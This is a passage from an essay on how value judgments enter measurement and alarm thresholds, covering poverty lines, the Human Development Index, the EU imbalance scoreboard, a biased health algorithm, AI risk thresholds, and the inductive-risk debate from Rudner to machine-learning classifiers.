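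The World Bank says that its method has not changed since 1990 and that the line still measures poverty by the standards of the world's poorest countries. It attributes much of the increase in the line to several of those countries raising their own lines after better household surveys recorded more consumption. This is a good defence against the charge that the bank moved the line to get a bigger number. But it is still a choice to define "extremely poor" as poor by the current standards of poor countries, rather than as unable to buy a fixed basket of goods. A reader who wants to know whether people can buy more than their parents could has reason to prefer the fixed basket.

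The same update also changed poverty estimates in different directions, depending on the region and the poverty line. The number of extremely poor people rose by 111 million in sub-Saharan Africa and fell by 45 million in South Asia, mostly because of new survey data for India. The number below the World Bank's higher line for lower-middle-income countries fell by 180 million. Progress since 1990 looked faster than in earlier estimates, because the revision raised the poverty rate for 1990 by six percentage points and the rate for 2022 by only 1.5. A donor who divides a budget by headcount would move money from South Asia to sub-Saharan Africa after this update. A campaigner could truthfully cite it as evidence that poverty is worse than people thought or that the world has reduced it faster.

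### The price of a year of life

Since 1990 the United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income into one number for each country. Its designers wanted an alternative to ranking countries by income alone. But any index that adds health to income implicitly sets how much income counts as equal to a given gain in health, even if no one chose that amount.

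In 2010 the index changed from an ordinary average of its three parts to a geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The purpose was to stop a country from making up for terrible health with high income at a constant rate. The exchange rate under the new formula is easy to work out. Let *L* be life expectancy, *y* income per person, and *L*₀ and *y*₀ the lowest values on the scale, which were 20 years and $163. Income enters the index as a logarithm. The extra income that exactly makes up for the loss of one year of life expectancy is then roughly

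*y* × ln(*y*/*y*₀) ÷ (*L* − *L*₀).

Zimbabwe had an income of about $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47, which gives 50 cents. Qatar had about $79,400 and 76 years, which gives about $8,800. Zimbabwe's figure is tiny because its income was just above the bottom of the scale, and in a geometric mean a small gain on a score close to zero has a very large effect.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, did this calculation for every country in the index. He found that a year of life was worth $0.51 in the index for Zimbabwe and about $9,000 for the richest countries. If Zimbabwe's government adopted a policy that raised incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year, its score would rise. A year of life was worth over 17,000 times more in the richest country than in the poorest, although income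 was only 460 times higher.

The Human Development Report Office rejected this reading. Its head of research, Rodríguez, argued in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and that societies may value other things as well. He therefore thought it was a mistake to read its trade-offs as the value of anything. In his view, the large gap between countries meant only that extra income does little for the capabilities of people who are already rich. Ravallion replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that the office could hardly call trade-offs irrelevant when it had changed the formula because the old ones were wrong.

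Ravallion's argument is stronger, even though Rodríguez is right that the index does not measure what Zimbabweans would pay for a longer life. An official who tries to raise the index will act on its exchange rate, whatever the index is supposed to measure. Ravallion also suspected that the designers of the index had not adequately considered which trade-offs were acceptable. If so, they made this value judgment without noticing it.

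A better formula is hard to find, though. The economist Sudhir Anand objected to the 2010 version because he thought a year of life should count the same in a rich country as in a poor one. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* examines that idea. Ravallion preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty. A later article, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. It proposes an index without the assumptions that cause either problem. Anyone who adopts that index still relies on a view of which trade-offs and rankings are sensible.

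### Unequal limits in the EU scoreboard

The European Union has an economic early-warning system that closely resembles a risk monitor. After the debt crisis that began in Greece, it set up a scoreboard of indicators for each member state, with a limit for each indicator. One indicator is the current-account balance, roughly what a country earns from the rest of the world minus what it pays out, averaged over three years. The scoreboard flags a deficit above 4% of GDP but a surplus only above 6%. A flag leads to no automatic penalty, because the European Commission first interprets the figures and then decides whether to open an in-depth review.

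There is a good argument for the difference. A country with a deficit depends on money from abroad, and foreign lenders can stop lending suddenly, as they did in several southern European countries. A country with a surplus does not face that danger, so if the monitor is meant to warn of crises, it should be more sensitive to deficits.

Critics answer that a surplus in one country has a matching deficit somewhere else. German savers and banks helped finance the borrowing in southern Europe. If early warnings go only to the borrowers, the pressure to adjust falls on them, and they may have to cut wages and spending even though the lenders could have helped by spending more. John Maynard Keynes made a similar argument in the 1940s, when he proposed an international payments system that would have charged countries for large surpluses as well as large deficits.

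This dispute is partly about facts, such as how often large surpluses come before trouble elsewhere, and partly about what "imbalance" means. The unequal limits are reasonable if an imbalance is a danger to the country that has it, but much harder to defend if it is a danger to the union as a whole. The higher limit for surpluses gave Germany two percentage points more room than a country with a deficit would have had, but Germany's average surplus eventually passed 6% and the Commission opened a review in November 2013.

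### Mixed claims

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2016) calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment, as the definitions of "imbalance" and "poverty" do. For example, a researcher can test the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being only after deciding whether well-being consists in pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, or functioning well. That judgment would be necessary even if the data were perfect, so mixed claims are a separate issue from inductive risk.

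The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed in 1961 that scientists could keep such judgments out of their work by making only conditional claims, such as "if well-being is satisfaction with life, then long commutes reduce it". Others would then say whether the condition is true.

Alexandrova objects that scientists would still have to choose which definitions to put after the "if". They can't study them all, since traditions have also identified well-being with knowledge of God and with meditative states. They can't just adopt a community's definition, because its members disagree. And leaving the choice to philosophers would waste what scientists know. Developmental psychologists, for example, treat a child's attachment to a carer as part of the child's well-being because they have seen how institutions harm orphans.

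Nagel's proposal has a further drawback for a monitor. A research report can give a separate result for each of five definitions, but a monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, so its designers have to choose one definition or a rule for combining several.

Alexandrova worries about two dangers. "Imposition" occurs when scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Her example is economists who proposed to measure national well-being only by the balance of people's positive and negative emotions, although citizens might also care about justice or mutual trust. "Inattention" occurs when scientists do not notice that they have made a value judgment. For example, a British Treasury economist once told a civil servant that cost–benefit analysis "is what evaluation means".

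To guard against these dangers, she sets three rules. Scientists should make explicit the values that their methods and measures presuppose, check whether those presuppositions hold up across people's disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. A claim that meets these rules is objective in a procedural sense, meaning that the community has had some control over the values in it and so has reason to trust them, even if nobody has proved them correct.

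The word "harm" does fairly well under these rules. Rivera and Holt's office can state that it counts harm in hours of lost care, then check whether a claim also holds under other measures. A month-long shutdown of a large hospital does more harm than a one-hour fault in its car park by any measure a sensible person would propose. The claim that an attack on a rural clinic does more harm than one on a rich private hospital is true by hours of care but may be false by cost, so the office would have to consult patients, hospitals and anyone else with a stake in the ranking. Alexandrova's rules do not guarantee that these groups will agree.

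Google DeepMind's finding that its AI model could change people's beliefs is an ordinary empirical claim. Calling the result manipulation makes it a mixed claim, because manipulation is a wrongful kind of influence. A test that counts changed beliefs will give the same score to a chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory with accurate evidence and one that deceives a voter about the date of an election.

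Designers could count only beliefs that the model changed by deceiving people. Nearly everyone would accept such cases as manipulation, so the measure would pass the second rule, but it would miss a chatbot that uses only true statements to frighten a lonely person into spending money. Counting appeals to fear as well would catch that chatbot, but it would also count an honest warning about smoking as manipulation. People disagree about where persuasion becomes improper, and more precise tests of belief won't settle that disagreement. If a company reports a "manipulation score" without saying which kinds of influence it counts, it risks both dangers that Alexandrova describes.

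### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A well-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American hospitals, which used a commercial algorithm to find patients who would benefit from extra help with complex illnesses, such as more nursing attention. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital.

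The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. It was built to predict the cost of a patient's care in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients, without using race. But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the cutoff score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

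The researchers then trained new versions of the algorithm on the same records, changing only the outcome it predicted. When it predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. Changing the variable nearly doubled that share without adding a racial preference to the algorithm.

The developer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the developer's parent company and told it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm was not discriminatory.

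An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict cost, but cost was a bad variable here by the hospital's own standard. Evidence about illness could show that the score was failing at its purpose, so this is a case of bias as well as an embedded value. The dispute over coal mines is different, because no further evidence would show that deaths per ton was the wrong measure.

### Compute, capability and estimated risk

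People who write rules for advanced AI can choose among three main variables: training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), capability (what the model can do in tests), and risk (an estimate of how likely the model is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three as bases for deciding when a model needs more safeguards.

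An invented example shows how much depends on the choice.

| | Training compute (operations) | Score on a hacking test | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 × 10²⁴ | 30 | The public, through a service that the developer monitors |
| Model B | 6 × 10²⁴ | 70 | Twenty vetted security firms |
| Model C | 3 × 10²⁴ | 55 | Anyone, as a download with removable safeguards |

A regulator would look at A first if it went by compute, and at B first if it went by capability. If it estimated risk, it might well start with C, because criminals could get hold of C and nobody could take it back, even though C has the least compute and only the second-highest score.

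Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training begins, and regulators can use it to identify the companies building the largest models. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and places extra duties on their developers. Of the three invented models, only A is above that threshold. But a regulator cannot tell from compute what a model learned, who will use it or how well the developer protects it, and an efficient developer can build a dangerous model with less compute. Koessler and colleagues call compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer inspection.

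Capability is closer to the danger, and developers can test it more reliably than they can estimate risk. But the tests cover only the abilities that somebody has written a test for, and the scores leave out the number of attackers, the state of people's defences, and whether the model is on a public website or in a locked laboratory. Two companies whose models have equal scores may therefore expose the public to very different risks.

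In principle, estimated risk covers all of that. Koessler and colleagues regard it as the ideal basis for a decision, and think that setting a limit on risk in advance would make it harder for a company to justify accepting more. But the estimates are still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable, use this to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Setting thresholds this way requires converting capabilities into expected harm, which involves further judgments.

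Koessler and colleagues also note that a method for deciding which risks are acceptable may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. Limits on risk fit most naturally with the view that the total of harms and benefits is what matters, but regulators can build in other principles. For example, oil and gas facilities in the United States have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. There is no obvious place for such a rule in a compute threshold, since the number of calculations doesn't depend on who the victims are.

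Experts have not settled on one variable. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Participants disagreed about what role compute should play. Some valued it because outsiders can verify it, while others thought that companies could game it and that it would soon be out of date. They widely agreed that regulators should not use compute alone to decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable, and that different thresholds should use different measures. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have suggested they are.

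Using all three variables in sequence is sensible, but the order matters. If compute is the first filter, models B and C may never reach the tests that would show what they can do. A regulator that is short of staff may accept this because the filter is easy to apply and spares small developers paperwork, but a hospital that criminals could attack with model C would have reason to prefer a different filter.

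### Turning rights into metrics

Deaths and financial losses can be counted, but the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights such as privacy, dignity and freedom from discrimination. Developers cannot test for these until somebody decides what to measure. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that such rights are "normatively ambiguous", meaning that people can reasonably interpret them in more than one way.

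A hiring tool can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. A hundred men and a hundred women apply for a job, and the employer regards 50 of the men and 30 of the women as qualified. One version of the tool selects 40 men and 24 women for interviews, all of them qualified. Qualified men and women then have the same 80% chance of an interview, but 40% of all the men get one and only 24% of all the women. Another version selects 32 men, all qualified, and 32 women. It interviews men and women at the same rate, but it selects only 64% of the qualified men and all of the qualified women, along with two women who are not qualified. Each version treats the sexes equally by one measure and unequally by the other. Choosing between them means deciding, among other things, whether an employer should make up for whatever caused the gap in qualifications.

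Existing law gives developers limited help. Orwat and colleagues point out that legislators often wrote rules on discrimination and data protection for judges, who weigh the circumstances of one case after the fact. A developer needs a general standard before the product goes on sale. Adding up violations across users creates another difficulty. If a provider reports that its system violates the privacy of 0.1% of users, readers will tend to set that figure against the benefits to the other 99.9%, but many people think that benefits to others cannot outweigh a right.

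Courts and parliaments usually settle what a right requires, but under the AI Act, companies and standards committees will make many of these choices, because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and technical standards fill in much of the detail. Orwat and colleagues worry that the choices will lack democratic legitimacy and call for further political and scientific debate about them. They also note that people affected by an AI system often cannot find out why it treated them as it did. If a woman fails to get an interview under the first version of the hiring tool but would have got one under the second, she is unlikely to learn that the provider had a choice.

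## Whether evidence alone can set a threshold

Once designers have chosen a variable, they still need to set a threshold. Rivera and Holt agreed on the errors that thresholds of 40 and 70 would produce, but disagreed about which threshold to use. A defender of the value-free ideal could call this a policy dispute that began after the scientific work had ended. According to the argument from inductive risk, however, scientists have to make such value judgments as part of doing science.

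### Drugs and belt buckles

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form. He did not rest it on the choice of research topics, which defenders of the value-free ideal already left to values, or on personal prejudices, which a good scientist tries to keep out of the work. He looked instead for a value judgment that even a perfect scientist would have to make. His argument runs as follows:

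1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

His example contrasts a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles that might be defective. Suppose tests give a 98% probability that the drug is safe and the same probability that the buckles are sound. Although the evidence is equally strong in both cases, a manufacturer could reasonably ship the buckles and hold back the drug, because a mistake about the drug could kill people and one about the buckles would only lead to some refunds.

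Rudner thought the point applied generally. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them that question. He also applied the argument to statistics. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about this level or the other usual ones, which became standard through practice rather than theory.

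His claim concerns what would justify accepting a hypothesis, so a scientist who never thinks about ethics is not a counterexample. Whether every scientist consciously weighs the moral consequences of an error is a separate question for sociologists and psychologists.

### Ambiguous slides in a dioxin study

Rudner placed the value judgment at the end of an inquiry, where a scientist accepts or rejects a conclusion. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists run the same risk of error earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals.

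Researchers choose a significance level as part of their method. A strict level makes them less likely to blame dioxin for tumours that arose by chance, but more likely to overlook tumours it caused. The first error tends to burden industry with needless regulation, and the second tends to leave the public exposed. Researchers could reduce both by using more animals, but when Douglas wrote, a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

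Her most striking case is about how data are classified. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years, and regulators came to rely on it heavily. In 1980 a pathologist re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990 seven pathologists examined the same slides again at the request of the paper industry. The table shows how many rats had liver tumours according to each reading.

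| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

In all three readings, rats given the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than rats given no dioxin, but the size of the difference depended on who read the slides. At 10 nanograms, the share of rats with tumours was higher than among untreated rats by about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin after the 1990 reading.

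Douglas does not show that anyone's values caused these differences. Pathologists had adopted a new system for classifying rat livers in the mid-1980s, and some of the change may reflect better science. But the new system still required judgment, since the seven pathologists in 1990 could not all agree and settled cases by majority vote. The more borderline slides a pathologist counts as cancer, the more the public is protected and the higher the cost to industry.

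Hiding from the pathologists which rats received dioxin would help if borderline slides were equally common in every group. In this study, most borderline slides came from the two higher-dose groups, where the slides also showed other signs of liver damage, so an experienced pathologist could tell which rats had received a large dose.

The same problem arises when interpreting a study's results, because regulators need to know what happens at doses lower than those tested. Toxicologists have traditionally assumed that every poison is harmless below some dose. Research on radiation suggested that one damaged cell can start a cancer, in which case no dose is completely safe. Douglas thinks both assumptions are plausible for dioxin, and regulators can declare a safe dose only if they accept the toxicologists' assumption.

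The same difficulty can affect the evidence that Rivera and Holt thought they shared. In their trial year, a threshold of 40 caught nine of ten real attacks. Suppose five other reports, all scoring below 40, concerned computer failures that nobody could explain. If the office's analysts had counted those failures as attacks, the same threshold would have caught nine of fifteen. Neither designer would see this choice in the final figures. Douglas argues that scientists have to weigh the consequences of errors in such choices themselves, because officials can't weigh a risk they never hear about.

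### Reporting only a probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that scientists must make value judgments if they accept hypotheses, and concluded that they should not accept hypotheses.

He imagined a scientist testing a batch of vaccine for live polio virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian wants to know whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkey and too weak for the child. If the scientist declares the batch safe, the doctor may take too great a risk, and if the scientist declares it unsafe, the monkey goes without a vaccine that was good enough. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for every case with less at stake. But the scientist can give both the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide.

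Jeffrey describes that decision with the example of a frozen lake. Suppose a skater thinks the ice has a 0.8 probability of holding. If an afternoon's skating is worth +1 to her and a soaking is worth −1, the expected value of trying the ice is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Staying on the bank is worth 0, so she should skate. For someone with a weak heart, a soaking might be worth −10. The expected value is then 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so he should stay on the bank. Both decisions use the same probability, so whoever measured the ice can report it without knowing which of them is asking.

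Rudner anticipated this proposal and answered that a scientist who settles on a probability *p* has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. His reply is convincing for private beliefs, since a person can be 80% confident of something without first deciding how confident she is. It is less convincing for a number in an official bulletin, because someone has to stop checking the data and publish it, and when to stop depends partly on how much harm a wrong number would do.

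Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that practical pressures force scientists who advise governments to make value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Suppose a ministry accepts probabilities only in steps of ten percentage points, and an adviser thinks the probability of an attack is about 15%. She has to report 10% or 20%, and she could reasonably ask which error would be worse.

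Douglas's dioxin case creates another difficulty for Jeffrey. A scientist who calculates the probability that dioxin causes cancer has to start from a count of tumours, and the count depends on how pathologists treated the borderline slides. (Winsberg has made a similar reply to Jeffrey from climate modelling.)

Jeffrey was less confident of his proposal than many later accounts suggest. He admitted that it faced "great difficulties" and that these might be fatal. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis a definite probability, it would be hard to carry out, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, whose textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities. But he insisted that no single verdict can suit everyone who will rely on it, and Rudner's reply does not answer that point.

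### Scientific standards and hedged claims

The philosopher Isaac Levi answered Rudner differently in 1960. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought they could do so by scientific values alone. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) explains and largely defends Levi's position. On Levi's view, a scientist commits herself to the rules of inference of her field. These rules may require a minimum probability, but that does not mean that her own preferences, or those of the people she works for, determine the minimum. Once committed, she does not need to make any further value judgments.

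Levi also separated accepting a hypothesis from acting on it, and Audi applies this distinction to Rudner's drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, but plan more tests and refuse to support its general use until they are complete. In Audi's account, she has judged as a scientist that the evidence is sufficient for belief, and as a responsible person that it is insufficient for giving the drug to thousands of patients.

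Levi's position depends on what sets the minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis, and in 1960 he left open whether the rules of inference would set the same minimum for every investigator. Audi grants that adopting a standard, such as a rule against accepting anything with a probability below 0.99, involves evaluation, but he denies that the evaluation has to be moral.

Purely scientific aims can conflict too. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, points out that anyone who forms a belief has to balance believing truths against avoiding falsehoods. A person who believed nothing would never be wrong, but would miss every truth. Epistemology does not determine how to weigh these aims. A physicist whose results have no practical use might weigh them by what helps physics to progress, so Levi may be right about her. But alerting a hospital is an action, so Levi's distinction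 supports moral judgment in that case, because even Audi leaves the decision to act to the scientist as a moral agent.

Audi mentions a puzzle that shows how much this difference matters. Suppose someone accepts every claim with a probability of at least 0.999. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, she will believe that each ticket will lose and also that one of them will win. Now suppose an office receives 1,000 reports, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a real attack, and ignores them all. The office has not contradicted itself, provided that nobody takes its silence to mean that each report is harmless. On average, it will miss one attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an attack would do and how much work it would take to check 1,000 reports, which a better rule for forming beliefs would not settle.

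Scientists might also avoid the moral question by claiming less. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) lists the philosopher Gregor Betz among those who think scientists can qualify their claims, state their uncertainties or put off judgment. An analyst who is unsure whether a report describes an attack could say only that between 1% and 30% of similar reports have described one. If the claim is cautious enough, nobody will have a serious reason to doubt it, and she will not have to weigh the consequences of error.

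Hedging can work for a written assessment, though the analyst still has to judge when a claim is cautious enough. A range from 0% to 100% cannot be wrong, but it gives the reader no information. An alarm leaves much less room for hedging. A nurse who hears a sepsis alarm either goes to the patient or does not, and the patient gets no warning while the monitor's designers put off choosing a threshold. They could add an amber level below the red one, but they would then have two thresholds to justify.

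### Whether values make a threshold less arbitrary

Uygun Tunç and Tunç think these objections still have force, but they want to refute the argument from inductive risk more fundamentally. They divide it into the claim that scientific standards cannot set how much evidence is enough without being arbitrary, and the claim that social values may legitimately do so instead.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç answer that the charge of arbitrariness adds nothing to fallibilism, the widely held view that people can know things without being certain of them. Fallibilists have to say where knowledge begins, and few conclude that knowledge therefore depends on morals. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also think Rudner and Douglas give significance levels too much importance. Scientists use a significance test to decide whether a difference in their data is real. To conclude that smoking causes cancer, they also have to use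 many other methods to rule out rival explanations.

An earlier version of *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025) argues that appealing to social values makes it harder to set a threshold. Scientists tend to resolve disputes about evidence over time because they share the aim of finding the truth. They have no such shared standard for disputes about social values, so a scientist who relies on those values to set a threshold replaces a hard question with a harder one and may also slip into wishful thinking. The 2025 revision adds that a conclusion is justified if a reliable procedure led to it. On this account, the value-free ideal guides a whole community in controlling its errors over the long run, and the remaining arbitrariness is mostly the familiar problem of drawing a line through a vague boundary.

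An appeal to values does not produce a unique threshold, as Rivera and Holt both appealed to values and reached different numbers. But there can be a good reason for a threshold even if other thresholds are also defensible. If Holt says that he treats a miss as 30 times worse than a false alarm, the hospitals can tell him why 30 is too low. They would have no reasoning to dispute if he said only that 70 is customary.

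The appeal to reliability also does not solve the office's problem. Each threshold is more reliable in a different sense, since a threshold of 40 catches more attacks and a threshold of 70 gives alarms that are more often right. The office cannot wait for the long run either, because the hospital needs to know today whether to shut down its network. Uygun Tunç and Tunç themselves separate whether evidence is sufficient for science from whether it is sufficient for a practical decision. They could therefore be entirely right about science even if a monitor's threshold still depended on moral and political values.

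### Conventions and instruments that nobody questions

Many people use thresholds without weighing what a careful person should weigh. Magnus describes a student who treats results below the 5% level as significant because a teacher told her to, and a physicist who orders a Geiger counter from a catalogue without knowing what each part does. Other people rely on software whose workings are a trade secret. A hospital laboratory technician may do all three. It would be strange to say that the blood test results he produces reflect his values, since he may not know that anyone made a trade-off.

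Requiring him to find out would lead to an infinite regress. If people had to weigh harms and benefits before forming any belief, they would need beliefs about those harms and benefits, and would have to weigh the harms and benefits of those beliefs too. Magnus therefore gives up the assumption that the values belong to the person who forms the belief. They may belong to the statisticians who set a convention, to a committee, or to people who died long ago. He borrows the term "value inertia" from Per Wikman-Svahn for the way an old practice preserves the values of its makers. In some cases the values belong to nobody. If an engineer on a deadline ships whatever works, the program will still have some balance between missing truths and accepting falsehoods, but no one chose it.

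This requires a small change to Rudner's argument. Someone would have to decide how much evidence is enough in order to justify the threshold, but that does not mean someone always does. Suppose a vendor tuned a sepsis alarm at a hospital with one nurse for every four patients, and a hospital with one nurse for every ten then bought it. False alarms do far more harm at the second hospital, because each one takes a nurse away from more patients. The trade-off no longer fits, even though the original threshold may have been sensible and no one at the second hospital need have been careless.

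Magnus thinks institutions need some means of revisiting a practice when its use or the prevailing values change. He does not conclude that they should reopen such questions constantly, since a laboratory that rebuilt its Geiger counters every month would get little other work done.

### Error costs inside a trained classifier

Many risk monitors contain a classifier trained on past cases. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that engineers put judgments about errors into such a classifier while building it, well before anyone decides whether to use it.

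His main example is a bank that wants to sort loan applicants into low and high risks. Engineers give a learning algorithm the records of past customers, including whether each one repaid. The program multiplies each fact about an applicant, such as income or savings, by a weight, adds up the results, and approves the loan if the total is above a threshold. The weights and threshold start at zero or small random numbers, and the algorithm adjusts them whenever the program misclassifies a past customer. It stops when it can't reduce the total penalty for errors without fitting quirks of the old records.

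Engineers have to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error. Suppose a bank could train either of two programs to screen customers. The first would reject 50 good customers and accept 10 bad ones, and the second would reject 20 good customers and accept 25 bad ones. If both errors carry a penalty of 1, the totals are 60 and 45, so the second program is better. If the penalty for accepting a bad customer rises to 5, the totals are 100 and 145, so the first is better. A bank that wants to grow and a bank that wants to be safe would therefore end up with different programs from the same records, without either misreading the evidence. For a program that screens for cancer, engineers would usually set a much higher penalty for missing a tumour than for calling a healthy patient back.

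When dangerous cases are rare, engineers cannot avoid this judgment by treating all errors alike and aiming for the highest accuracy, as Karaca shows. Suppose Rivera and Holt's office received 4,000 reports in its trial year, ten of them real attacks. A threshold of 40 led to one miss and 200 false alarms, an accuracy of 95.0%. A threshold of 70 led to four misses and 20 false alarms, an accuracy of 99.4%. An office that never sent an alert would have missed all ten attacks but had an accuracy of 99.75%.

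Karaca recommends other measures for such cases, including the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a program catches with the share of its flags that are correct. He regards the reasons for choosing among these measures as purely epistemic, because they concern how well a measure handles rare cases. This is doubtful for F1. In the office's trial year, F1 is 0.08 at a threshold of 40 and 0.33 at a threshold of 70. An engineer who picked the higher score would have sided with Holt, perhaps without knowing there was anything to dispute. Rivera could fairly object that the formula gives too little weight to the three extra attacks caught at the lower threshold.

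Karaca thinks one part of the work is free of social values. Once the engineers have chosen the test cases and the measure, they can compare the program's answers with the correct ones, and the result is a fact. Karaca sees this as a limit on the role of values in science, and as partial support for Jeffrey. Whether the program performs well enough for its intended use, however, depends on the values of the people who will use it.

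### What fills the gap between data and model

Some philosophers start from underdetermination, the fact that any set of data is compatible with many different theories or models. A learning algorithm has to favour some of these over others, so it needs assumptions that the data did not supply. Gabbrielle Johnson argues that these assumptions bring in social values even when they look purely scientific. She mentions a sleeping drug whose makers had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating all patients alike looked like a preference for simplicity, but it took men's bodies as the standard, and women received doses that were too high. Ravit Dotan relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm does well in every possible situation. She infers that a model cannot be chosen on accuracy alone and that other values are natural candidates to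 help.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds these arguments hasty, because knowledge about the subject can fill much of the gap. His example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in the late 1980s to read handwritten digits. They designed it on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. The engineers adopted this assumption, which the data did not supply, because they believed it was true of images and would make the program more accurate. If a sceptic replies that no such assumption has an ultimate justification, Sterkenburg answers that moral values could not supply one either.

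Sterkenburg concedes that engineers can't avoid non-epistemic choices. LeCun's team, for example, judged that reading postcodes was worth automating and that envelopes from the post office in Buffalo, New York, were representative enough to train on, and they measured error in a way that suited their algorithm. He adds that evidence does not force engineers to count all errors equally, though Karaca treats equal penalties as simply a way to maximise accuracy. Many of these choices are practical rather than moral, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether to group the two together. He also sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which he says people generally consider the strongest of this kind.

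It is stronger for a monitor because better knowledge doesn't remove it. In the trial year, three of the 183 reports that scored between 40 and 70 were real attacks, or about 1.6%. Even if the office knew that 1.6% was exactly right and that no further test could tell those reports apart, Rivera and Holt would still have to decide whether a 1.6% chance of an attack was worth an alert.

### Alerts and published probabilities

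The argument from inductive risk still holds without its most disputed premise when it is applied to a monitor that must either alert or stay silent. Jeffrey and Levi questioned whether scientists must accept hypotheses, or accept them as a basis for action. An alarm's designers need a rule for acting when an attack might be under way, and they can choose one without accepting that it is. Any rule, including permanent silence, will lead to some pattern of misses and false alarms. The premise that evidence falls short of certainty clearly holds, since a warning is useful only before the facts are settled. To justify the rule, a designer therefore has to say how bad each error would be, even if, as Magnus points out, the monitor's users never ask.

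However, the value judgment is not always contestable. If a report has a 99% chance of being an attack and a check takes ten minutes, any sensible weighing of a missed attack against an unnecessary check favors an alert. The designers' values affect the decision in less obvious cases, and a monitor whose variable better separates attacks from harmless reports will have fewer of these cases.

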